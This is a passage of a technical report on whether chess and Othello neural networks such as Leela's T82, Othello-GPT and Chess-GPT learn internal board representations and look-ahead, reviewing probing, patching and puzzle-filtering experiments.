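# Evidence of learned look-ahead in neural networks trained on chess and game records

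## What the networks are trained to predict, and what would count as search

Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves by search. The program tries a move, the opponent's replies, and its own answers to those, then scores the position at the end of each line and plays the move whose line scores best. Researchers have since built neural networks that go from a position to a move in a single pass, without a search program, and some of them play well. By 2024, the network inside the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) had reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when playing without the engine's search. One proposed explanation for the strength of such networks is learned look-ahead, in which the network represents future moves within that single pass and uses them to choose its current move.

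These networks learn from records, which may contain moves people played, an engine's evaluations or the results of a search program, and most of those records come from players who looked ahead. One could argue that a network must also look ahead to predict them well, since nothing else yields the right moves reliably. The alternative explanation is pattern recognition, in which the network picks a move from features of the present position without working through what follows. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give the knight fork as an example in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could learn to play forks purely from what they look like on the board. Memory of past positions cannot explain much, because virtually every new game reaches boards that the training data never contained,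 as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

"Move" here means one turn by one side, which chess players call a ply. The 3rd move of a line is therefore the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. A position's principal variation is the best sequence of moves for both sides from that position.

### Policy, value and the search around them

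Given a position, a policy network assigns a probability to every legal move, and a value network estimates how the game will end. Leela's value network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Leela combines the policy and value networks into one, with a shared body and a small output module, called a head, for each.

The engine combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), following AlphaZero, the DeepMind program of 2018 that learned chess by playing against itself. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's search runs. For each legal move a in a position s, the program stores the policy's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of everything it has evaluated below that move. It then starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and at every step follows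 the move with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which the program has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. On arriving at a position it has not yet evaluated, the program runs the network once, stores the policy's probabilities for the new moves, and passes the value back up the path, flipping the sign at each move because a good position for one side is a bad one for the other. When the visits run out, the engine plays the move at the root that received the most.

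All of this happens outside the network. Studies of learned look-ahead switch it off and take the policy's answer from one pass. But the search leaves its mark on the network through training, because the visit counts are what the policy learns to predict. While the engine plays training games against itself, it records for every position how the search divided its visits among the legal moves. The target probability of a move is its share of the visits, and training lowers the cross-entropy between those shares and the network's own probabilities p(a):

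L = −Σ_a [ N(a) / Σ_b N(b) ] · log p(a)

Suppose a search makes 800 visits and spends 600 of them on one move, 150 on another and 50 on a third. The targets are 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. A network that gives these moves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.85 (with natural logarithms). A network that reproduces the targets exactly has a loss of about 0.70, the lowest possible for this position.

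A total of 800 visits is realistic. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on two sets of puzzle positions, using the settings that generated the training data for T82, the Leela network that most look-ahead studies examine. The search stopped after a median of 809 visits on one set and 861 on the other. The network therefore has one pass to match a target that condenses hundreds of evaluations.

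According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's developers trained T82 by supervised learning on searches guided by an earlier network, rather than putting T82 itself through the self-play loop. Training on a fixed set of old games avoids the need to generate new ones, which is by far the most resource-intensive part of AlphaZero's method, as Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer*. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained their own chess networks on such a fixed set and saw no loss of quality in early tests.

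T82's policy learned to predict the result of a search, given as the share of visits each move received at the root. This target does not include the lines the search examined, so if T82 represents future moves, it learned to do so without being shown the search tree.

### Six networks and their targets

Ruoss and colleagues, at DeepMind, took positions from human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. Their main network receives a position and one candidate move, and predicts which of 128 bins contains Stockfish's winning percentage for that move. To choose a move, a small program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in an average position, and picks the move with the highest prediction. They call the result searchless, which is fair in that nothing explores the replies. But the candidate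 first moves are compared outside the network, and evidence about how the network ranks moves would have to account for that. They also trained a variant that predicts Stockfish's preferred move in a single pass.

Maia-3, built by Monroe and colleagues, predicts the move that a human played, good or bad. It was trained on blitz games, in which the players have only minutes, and the developers discarded moves made when a player was nearly out of time. The network also receives both players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. It turns a rating k into a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, with weight (5000 − k)/5000 on the vector for 0. A rating of 1500 thus gives 70% weight to the vector for 0 and 30% to the vector for 5000. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that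 this design lets an experimenter change the strength of the predicted player without changing any learned weights.

Two further networks learn only from lists of moves, as language models learn from text. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), and Adam Karvonen trained Chess-GPT for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Chess-GPT learned from games between people. The most studied version of Othello-GPT learned from games in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. Choosing those moves involved no look-ahead, and the best possible predictor of them needs to know only which moves are legal.

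| Network | Input | Training target | Did the players or engines behind the target search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | The moves so far | The next move | No: random legal moves |
| Chess-GPT | The text of the game so far | The next character of the text | Yes, as far as human players look ahead |
| Maia-3 | 64 squares, now and in the 7 preceding positions; both players' ratings | The move the human played; the result of the game | Yes, as far as people do in blitz |
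| DeepMind's searchless transformer | The position as a line of 77 characters; one candidate move | Stockfish 16's winning percentage for that move | Yes: Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move |
| Leela T82 | 64 squares, now and in the 7 preceding positions | Shares of visits at the root of an MCTS; the result of the game | Yes: MCTS with an earlier network |
| Leela BT4 | 64 squares | As for T82 | Yes: MCTS in self-play |

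*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes BT4, a newer Leela network. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) puts BT4's policy, without search, 270 Elo points above that of T78, the project's strongest convolutional network. Sources disagree about the architecture of T82. Ruoss and colleagues, who could find no published description of it at the time, list it as convolutional, while Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues, who studied its internal activations, describe it as a transformer.

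### Inside the transformer

All six networks are transformers, the architecture also used in large language models. A transformer receives its input as a series of tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn computes an update and adds it to these vectors. The running total, called the residual stream, carries information from the input to the output.

Within a layer, a feed-forward part works on each token separately, while attention heads move information between tokens. For token i, a head computes a weight for every token j,

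α_ij = softmax_j [ (x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)ᵀ / √d ]

where x_i and x_j are the tokens' vectors, W^Q and W^K are learned matrices, d is a scaling constant set by the vectors' size, and the softmax makes the weights positive and gives them a sum of one. The head then passes to token i a sum of information from all the tokens, in proportion to these weights. A single weight α_ij is thus a channel from one token to another, and an experimenter can close it.

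The networks differ in what their tokens represent. In Othello-GPT each token is a move, and in Chess-GPT each is a character of the game's text. In these two networks, a token can use information only from the tokens before it, and the input does not include the positions of the pieces. In Leela and Maia-3 the tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and each can use information from all the others.

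T82 has 15 layers with 24 heads each, or 360 heads in all, and represents each square with 768 numbers. Jenner and colleagues count about 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million. Every head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which makes about 1.5 million in the whole network. The input for each square includes which piece stands on it, with the board oriented to the side to move. It also includes a fixed list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn the geometry of single moves. A module called smolgen uses the whole board to compute an extra term for the attention scores, so the same head can behave differently in different kinds of position.

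The policy head computes a move's score from the final vectors of just two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one where it lands (the target). Any information used to score a move must therefore be on that move's own squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the same might hold earlier in the network and for later moves of the line, so they looked for information about those moves on their source and target squares.

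They also trained the network a little further, until it gave the same answers without the game history. The original T82 takes in the seven preceding positions as well as the current one, which is awkward for experiments that slightly change the board, because each changed board would need a plausible history. They found the modified network as strong as the original. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also uses the modified version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly keep the original.

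### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The experimenter collects activations for many positions, labels each with the fact (the piece on e4, say, or the 3rd move of the principal variation), trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that a simple model can extract the information from the activations, but the information may still have no influence on the network's output. The probe may also have computed the fact itself from raw information about the board, so careful experimenters train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores.

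To find out whether a component influences the network's output, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how much the output changes. It can target as little as one of the 1.5 million attention weights. Ablation is also crude, because zero may be a value that never occurs in normal use, and any kind of damage can make the network choose a worse move. Ablating other components of the same type shows how much of the effect comes from damage in general.

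Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the network produces on a slightly different board. The experimenter runs the network on the original ("clean") position and on an altered ("corrupted") one. The experimenter then runs the clean position again, with the activation of one square in one layer copied from the corrupted run. If the network now gives the correct move a lower probability, that square in that layer held information that the network needed and that the alteration had changed.

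If the alteration makes the best move bad for an obvious reason, patching will pick out whatever detects that reason. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes for each position by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece. They kept the changes that lowered T82's probability for the best move below 10% but barely affected a much smaller, weaker network, then chose the one that affected the weaker network least. Because the chosen change matters to the strong network but has little effect on the weak one, look-ahead is a more likely cause of the patching effects, though a strong network may also have learned subtler patterns than a weak one.

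Most of these experiments report their effects in log odds. For a move of probability p, the log odds are log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. If a patch lowers its log odds by 1.88, the average that Jenner and colleagues found for one important square, the odds become e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, and the probability falls to 0.153/1.153, about 13%. For a move that starts at 90%, the same drop lowers the odds from 9 to about 1.37 and the probability to 58%, so the move remains the network's first choice. A large average effect in log odds therefore shows that the network relied on what was patched, but how often the patch would change the network's chosen move has to be counted separately.

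### A ladder of claims

"The network searches" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Evidence for a weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a stronger one, so it helps to order the claims by strength.

The most modest claim is that the network represents the board, so that one can read the current position from its activations. The basic evidence is a probe that does much better on the trained network than a control probe does on a random network. Stronger evidence is an intervention that edits the represented board and changes the predicted moves to match. Representing the board would be a real finding for Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, which receive only a list of moves, but it is trivial for Leela, which receives the board as input.

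To support the claim that the network represents future moves, a probe has to recover, say, the 3rd move of the principal variation from activations computed before the 1st is played. The control on a random network and the choice of positions matter more here. If the opponent has several good replies, there may be no single 3rd move to find, so the test works best where each reply is forced. Even a very accurate probe does not show whether the network found the 3rd move by working through the line or from features of the current position that already make a certain square important.

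To count as look-ahead here, a network's representations of future moves must also affect its choice of the current move. Only patching or ablation can show this. Intervening on activations that specifically encode the future move should have a large effect compared with similar interventions elsewhere. Such activations are difficult to isolate when the future move's square also matters in the current position. Jenner and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they test it on hard tactical puzzles, where look-ahead is most likely to help.

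To perform internal search, a network would have to represent more than one line of play, assign something like an outcome to each, and choose its move by comparing them. Spreading probability over several moves is not enough, because every policy network does that, including one that relies only on patterns. An experiment could test for search by changing the represented outcome of one line and checking whether the network's choice shifts toward another. Jenner and colleagues list this kind of comparison among the things they did not test, and they reserve the word "search" for it.

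The strongest claim is that the network represents an objective and picks the line that scores best by it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that is itself an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and a network of this kind would be one. Leela's value head predicts the result of the game from the same body that feeds the policy head. This doesn't prove the claim, because the two heads can draw on different information in that body, and a network can estimate who is winning without using the estimate to choose a move. To prove it, an experimenter would have to find the quantity by which the network ranks its lines, alter it, and show that the chosen moves change accordingly in many kinds of positions.

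## How a network trained on lists of moves works out the board

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT receive only a list of moves, so they are the natural models for testing the most modest claim considered in this report, that a network represents the board.

### What a predictor gains by tracking the position

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the square of each new disc, not the colour changes.

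Suppose a record begins C5, C4, C3. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black's C5 traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White's C4 traps the disc on D4 and turns it white. Black's C3 then turns the discs on C4 and D4 black. White's only remaining disc is on E4, and its legal moves are B4, C6 and E6. B4 is legal only because C4 and D4 are both black. Yet White placed the disc on C4, and the disc on D4 has changed colour twice, although D4 never appears in the list. A predictor that gave each disc the colour of the player who placed it would treat C4 as white and wrongly rule out B4.

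Different records can also lead to the same position. In chess, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 put the same pieces on the same squares. A network that works out the position can apply what it learned from one of these records to the other. Toshniwal and colleagues, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), found that giving a chess network access to the board during training improved its predictions when it had few games to learn from. They could query their networks about the board with simple prompts, but they did not look for a representation of the board inside the networks.

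### Othello-GPT and its two sets of games

Li and colleagues, who built Othello-GPT, examined the network's internals. They trained the same 8-layer transformer on two sets of Othello games. One held 20 million games of random legal moves. The other held about 140,000 championship games from two online archives, and they used four-fifths of these games for training. The training sets therefore differ in size by a factor of nearly 180, as well as in whether the moves were chosen to win.

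On games outside the training data, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the random-games network, 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on random games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. On test sequences absent from its training data, the new copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

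They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The linear probes took a weighted sum of the activations, while the nonlinear ones had an extra layer between the activations and the output. The table gives the lowest error each kind reached at any layer of the network. For comparison, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
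|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even the untrained network preserves some information about which moves occurred, so a probe on it beats guessing. But the nonlinear probe's extra layer barely improves its accuracy there, so the probe is unlikely to be computing the board by itself.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked one square, for example E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers otherwise use information from before the edit and undo the change. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves it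 included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Memory of training games cannot explain the second result, because none of those games contained such a position.

The same edits show which squares matter for a given prediction. In the random-games network, these were almost exclusively the squares that make the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, which fits its training, since strong players consider much more than legality when choosing a move. This does not show that the network looks ahead, because all of these squares are part of the current position.

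### "Mine" and "theirs"

Linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT accurately when each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the random-games network again using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The probes' accuracy rose from 90.9% early in the network to 99.6% near its end. Linear probes with black and white as the labels never got above about 75%, which had suggested that the network stores the board in a complicated form.

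The labels "black" and "white" carry the same information as "mine" and "yours" once one knows whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Working out the colour this way takes a probe with an extra layer, because a weighted sum cannot express an either-or condition like this one. The "mine" and "yours" code also suits the task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

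A high score could be misleading if most of the board can be guessed from where the discs were placed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore measures a baseline, which is how accurately the board can be predicted without working out any colour changes. The linear probe for black and white scores about 74%, which is below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scores 99%, which covers 92% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. So the trained network represents the results of the captures.

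The simpler code also let Nanda and colleagues make simpler edits, by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also found a direction for the discs that the latest move had turned over. Subtracting it for one such disc moved the predictions most of the way toward those for the board on which that disc had kept its colour.

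From about the 30th move of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. The order should be the reverse if the network first computes the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so the network may be able to use simpler rules that need only part of the board. Yet editing the network's internal board still worked on late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that computing the board is only one of the ways the network reaches its predictions.

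The basic finding also holds in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy by an unsupervised method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that linear board representations appear even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and grow stronger with depth.

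### Chess-GPT and the strength of the players

Most of this evidence comes from random games. When researchers tried the same board edits on the championship network, they got poor results. Karvonen suspected that the championship dataset was too small, and turned to chess because billions of human games are available online. He trained two versions of Chess-GPT on 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

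The notation in these games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", gives the piece and the square where it lands but usually not the square it came from, so here too interpreting a move depends on knowing the position. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against Stockfish 16 at its lowest setting, roughly 1300 Elo, they scored 46% and 64%, counting a draw as half a win. By the tenth turn, none of the 100 games sampled from these matches still matched a game in the training data.

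Karvonen trained linear probes to assign each square to one of 13 classes (six kinds of piece for each side, plus "blank"). The best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks of the same shape. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller network. The larger one reached comparable accuracy only at layer 12, so it spreads the computation over more layers.

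To edit the network's representation of the board, he chose a piece that the network was about to move, say the pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 such positions and checked whether they would be legal with the piece gone. Without the edit, only about 41% were, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 90.4% were legal in the smaller network and 92.0% in the larger one. The edits could also blur the represented positions of other pieces. Even so, training on games between people can produce a board representation that the network uses, which results from the championship network had left in doubt.

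In human games, unlike random ones, some players are better than others. Estimating players' strength can help a network predict their moves, and Karvonen found that Chess-GPT does this even though, unlike Maia-3, it is given only the moves. A linear probe could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 88.6% accuracy in the smaller network and 90.5% in the larger one, compared with about 70% in untrained networks. The gap was less impressive when he had the probe predict the rating itself, with an average error of 150 Elo points against 215 for an untrained network, because most players in the data had similar ratings.

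Karvonen then edited the estimate. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the resulting "skill vector" to the network as it played. The table gives the win rates against Stockfish's lowest level over 5,000 games. In half of the conditions, the games started from boards scrambled by 20 random moves.

| Network and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
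|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen argues that the network played worse in the scrambled games because their 20 random moves look like the work of very weak players, and the network predicts that the weak play will continue. His probe supports this, because it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Part of the drop in strength therefore came from the network doing what it was trained to do, and the skill vector reversed much of it. The vector helped less from a normal start, perhaps because the players in the data, who averaged 1,690 Elo, were already stronger than the network.

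### A bag of heuristics

None of these experiments shows how a network computes the board. Updating the board one move at a time from the opening position would take up to 60 steps in Othello, and Othello-GPT has only 8 layers. A transformer also can't start each move's computation from the previous move's finished board. If the board for move 20 is finished at a certain layer, the computation for move 21 has to go through that same layer without using it.

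*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by jylin04 and colleagues, argues that the network combines many local rules that are each right most of the time. One rule applies when a player places a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is wrong if B4 or C4 was "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake. The represented colour of a square often switches back and forth across the layers before it settles.

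The network seems to work out legal moves from the board in a similar way. By the report's count, 1,036 arrangements of discs can make a particular move legal. The researchers treated each neuron in the feed-forward layers as a detector that was on when its activation passed a threshold. In three of the later layers, neurons tied to a single move covered 75.2% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching such neurons off had a real but small effect in most layers, lowering the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons make legal moves less likely, perhaps to even out the predictions. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges become playable only later in the game.

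The report does not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, and it notes that Othello-GPT may be large enough for its task to store thousands of special cases. A commenter on the report made a good objection to the contrast between a "bag" and an "algorithm": an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran all at once instead of step by step. Which one the network has would then depend on whether some short description generates all the rules, and the report doesn't settle that.

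A network that works out the board from rules of thumb still represents the board, and researchers can read and edit that representation. But it will be unreliable where the rules of thumb fail, and the next tests are designed to find such failures.

### Two tests of coherence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, point out that a network can predict legal moves very well without tracking anything about the board. They imagine a Connect-4 board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, on which players drop discs until it is full. A predictor that picks columns at random would name a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

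Two of their own tests compare whole continuations. The compression test takes two records that lead to the same board and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two records that lead to different boards and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the continuations it identifies that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct continuations that it identifies. In a third test, they let the network play but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one, and counted how many games stayed legal to the end. They ran all three tests on the original Othello networks.

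| Test | Championship network | Random-games network |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The network trained on random games passes nearly perfectly, whether or not it relies on a bag of heuristics. The network trained on championship games fails badly, though its score of zero for compression overstates the failure. A continuation counts as allowed only if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%, and one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair of records. A network that has learned expert play gives many legal moves a probability near 1%, so small differences between two records can push a move across the threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World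 Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that avoids such sensitive thresholds. The championship network's failures after moves were replaced are harder to attribute to the threshold, because in that test the network only had to keep its own moves legal.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, where data were plentiful, so the small number of championship games may not explain it. A network trained on 31 million near-shortest routes had a distinction recall of 0.24, while one trained on 91 million random walks had 1.00. Records of purposeful play or travel cover only a small part of what the rules allow, and a network can predict them well without learning the rest. Results from Chess-GPT suggest that enough human games can make up for much of this limited coverage. It still won some games after 20 random moves, a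 bigger disruption than the one that ruined the championship network's play, though chess and Othello differ in too many ways to compare the two results directly.

### What carries over to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks that have learned a game use the board when they learn something else. The researchers trained several kinds of network on random legal Othello games, then trained them further on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, each board had a random label of 0 or 1, which all records leading to that board shared. A network that uses the board should then give the same output for records that lead to the same board and distinguish between records that lead to different ones.

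On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 for identical boards and 0.624 for different ones. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning the game did not help by this measure. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.458 on those pairs and 0.625 on the others. Vafa and colleagues conclude that its learning is biased more toward sets of legal moves than toward boards. When they trained another kind of network to write out the full board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves were still right. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues saw late in the game, where the probes became less accurate and the network often computed the legal moves before the board.

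The Othello training helped a great deal, however, when the transformer was also trained on questions with a meaningful link to the board. It correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a transformer without the Othello training. When the question was which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%.

These findings are compatible if the network stores the board square by square, as the probes suggest. Two boards that differ in one disc would then have similar activations, and a network would struggle to learn unrelated labels for them from 100 examples. Counting discs would be easier, because it is close to a sum over squares. This conjecture would explain why the network does badly on arbitrary labels for whole boards but well on questions about what is on them.

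### From the board to the player

Of the two Othello networks, the one trained on random games has the better representation of the board on every test that researchers ran on both. Its probe error is lower, its continuations are more coherent, and its play holds up under disruption. No player chose the moves in its training games, so a network can learn an accurate board from games that involved no search, and finding such a board in a network is not evidence that the network searches. Whether a move is legal depends on the position, so recovering the position from the list of moves helps a network predict legal moves well.

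Chess-GPT also infers the players' strength from the list of moves. This does not show that it recovers their calculations. The board follows from the moves by fixed rules, and strength affects every move, so the text contains plenty of evidence about both. It contains much less about the lines a player considered and rejected, which a network would have to work out anew. Karvonen did not probe for future moves, and his skill vector does not settle whether the network calculates ahead, because better pattern recognition would raise the win rate just as deeper calculation would. The experiments that do look for future moves inside a network are those on Leela.

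## How the Leela chess network stores and uses future moves

Jenner and colleagues' running example is a puzzle they gave to Leela's T82 network, in which White wins by sacrificing a knight. The black king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves the knight to g6, checking the king, and Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn. This opens the h-file, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate.

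The 1st move, knight to g6, would be rejected by a simple rule against putting knights where pawns can take them. It is a good move because of the 3rd move, rook to h4. T82 still gives knight to g6 a probability of at least 50% in a single pass. The study tests whether the network represents rook to h4 while it is choosing the 1st move, and whether that representation affects the choice.

The June 2024 preprint called the findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead". The final version, published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, calls them "clear evidence" and adds results for the value head.

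### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Lichess automatically generates its puzzles from games between people. In each one, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and the database lists the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves. Many of these are easy to solve from patterns alone, so they used a second, much weaker Leela network, Little Demon 2, to remove the easy ones. Little Demon 2 is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times smaller than T82.

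| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The weak network gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | The moves are hard to find from simple patterns |
| T82 gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | The network solves the puzzle, so the researchers know which line to look for |
| The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | The reply is clear, so there is one 3rd move to look for |

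The first two conditions apply to every move the player makes in the line. In the example, the weak network must give a low probability to knight to g6 in the starting position and to rook to h4 in the position after the capture. T82 must give both moves a high probability. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed, and most of the others failed because the weak network could solve them.

Lichess also rates how hard each puzzle is for people, but a puzzle that is hard for people may be easy for a network, and vice versa. Comparing two networks avoids this problem. It also narrows the question to what T82 does in positions where it outplays a small network.

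Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve their results. However, the idea of filtering came from early experiments. In a post about the project, they write that ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as they removed the puzzles the weak network could solve. The effects they report therefore hold for the positions where such effects are easiest to find. In the comments on the post, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

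It is not known whether T82 looks ahead in those ordinary positions. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place, because a network probably has trouble switching a mechanism off completely. If he is right, removing the look-ahead would change little in positions where simpler rules already determine the move. No experiment in the study tests this guess.

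T82 had to solve the puzzle because all of the methods look for one particular line inside the network, and when the network fails, it could be representing any of many wrong lines. In their preprint, Jenner and colleagues also saw no reason to expect the best line inside a network that had failed to find it. They dropped that claim from the final version, which says only that it is unclear which line to look for. This left open whether the network represents the best line when it fails, and Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the main interventions on puzzles that the network gets wrong.

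The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. The 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones. Usually this means that the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6 in the example. Sacrifices are probably harder for the weak network, so more of them passed the filter. This matters for the results below, because the effects are generally much stronger on puzzles where both moves land on the same square.

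### Choosing what to change on the board

Activation patching needs a second, altered board for each puzzle. If the two boards differ too much, patching almost anything will change the output. When the researchers used an unrelated puzzle as the second board, many parts of the network seemed important, which did not help them locate anything. Small changes made by hand worked much better, as long as they spoiled the best move for a non-obvious reason. The researchers then used Little Demon 2 to automate the choice of changes.

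In the example, the changed square is h6. The rook on h4 checks the king through h5, h6 and h7, so the mate works only if h6 is empty. If h6 is occupied, the rook gives no check, and White has given up the knight without getting the mate. The knight, the pawn that takes it and the square g6 are the same on both boards, so a network that evaluates knight to g6 only by what surrounds g6 would rate the move about the same on both.

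A program took the small changes that spoiled the best move for T82 and discarded any that lowered the move's log odds in the weak network by more than 0.2. This limit is strict, since a fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 10% only to about 8.3%. The filter removed changes that make the move bad for an obvious reason, such as placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the square the piece would land on.

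The program also discarded changes that improved the player's position too much, raising T82's estimate of the probability of winning minus that of losing by more than 0.1. Such changes often spoil the best move only by offering a better one, for example by leaving the opponent's queen open to capture. From the remaining changes, the program picked the one with the smallest effect on the weak network, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

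### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues used a clean and an altered board for each puzzle. They patched the network's activations on one square in one layer at a time and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell.

In the example, the most important square changes across the layers. In an early layer it is h6, in the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give mate, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to land. Averages over the whole dataset show the same pattern. The early and late results are expected. The two inputs differ only on the altered square, so any difference must start there, and by the end the information must be on the move's own squares, where the policy head reads it.

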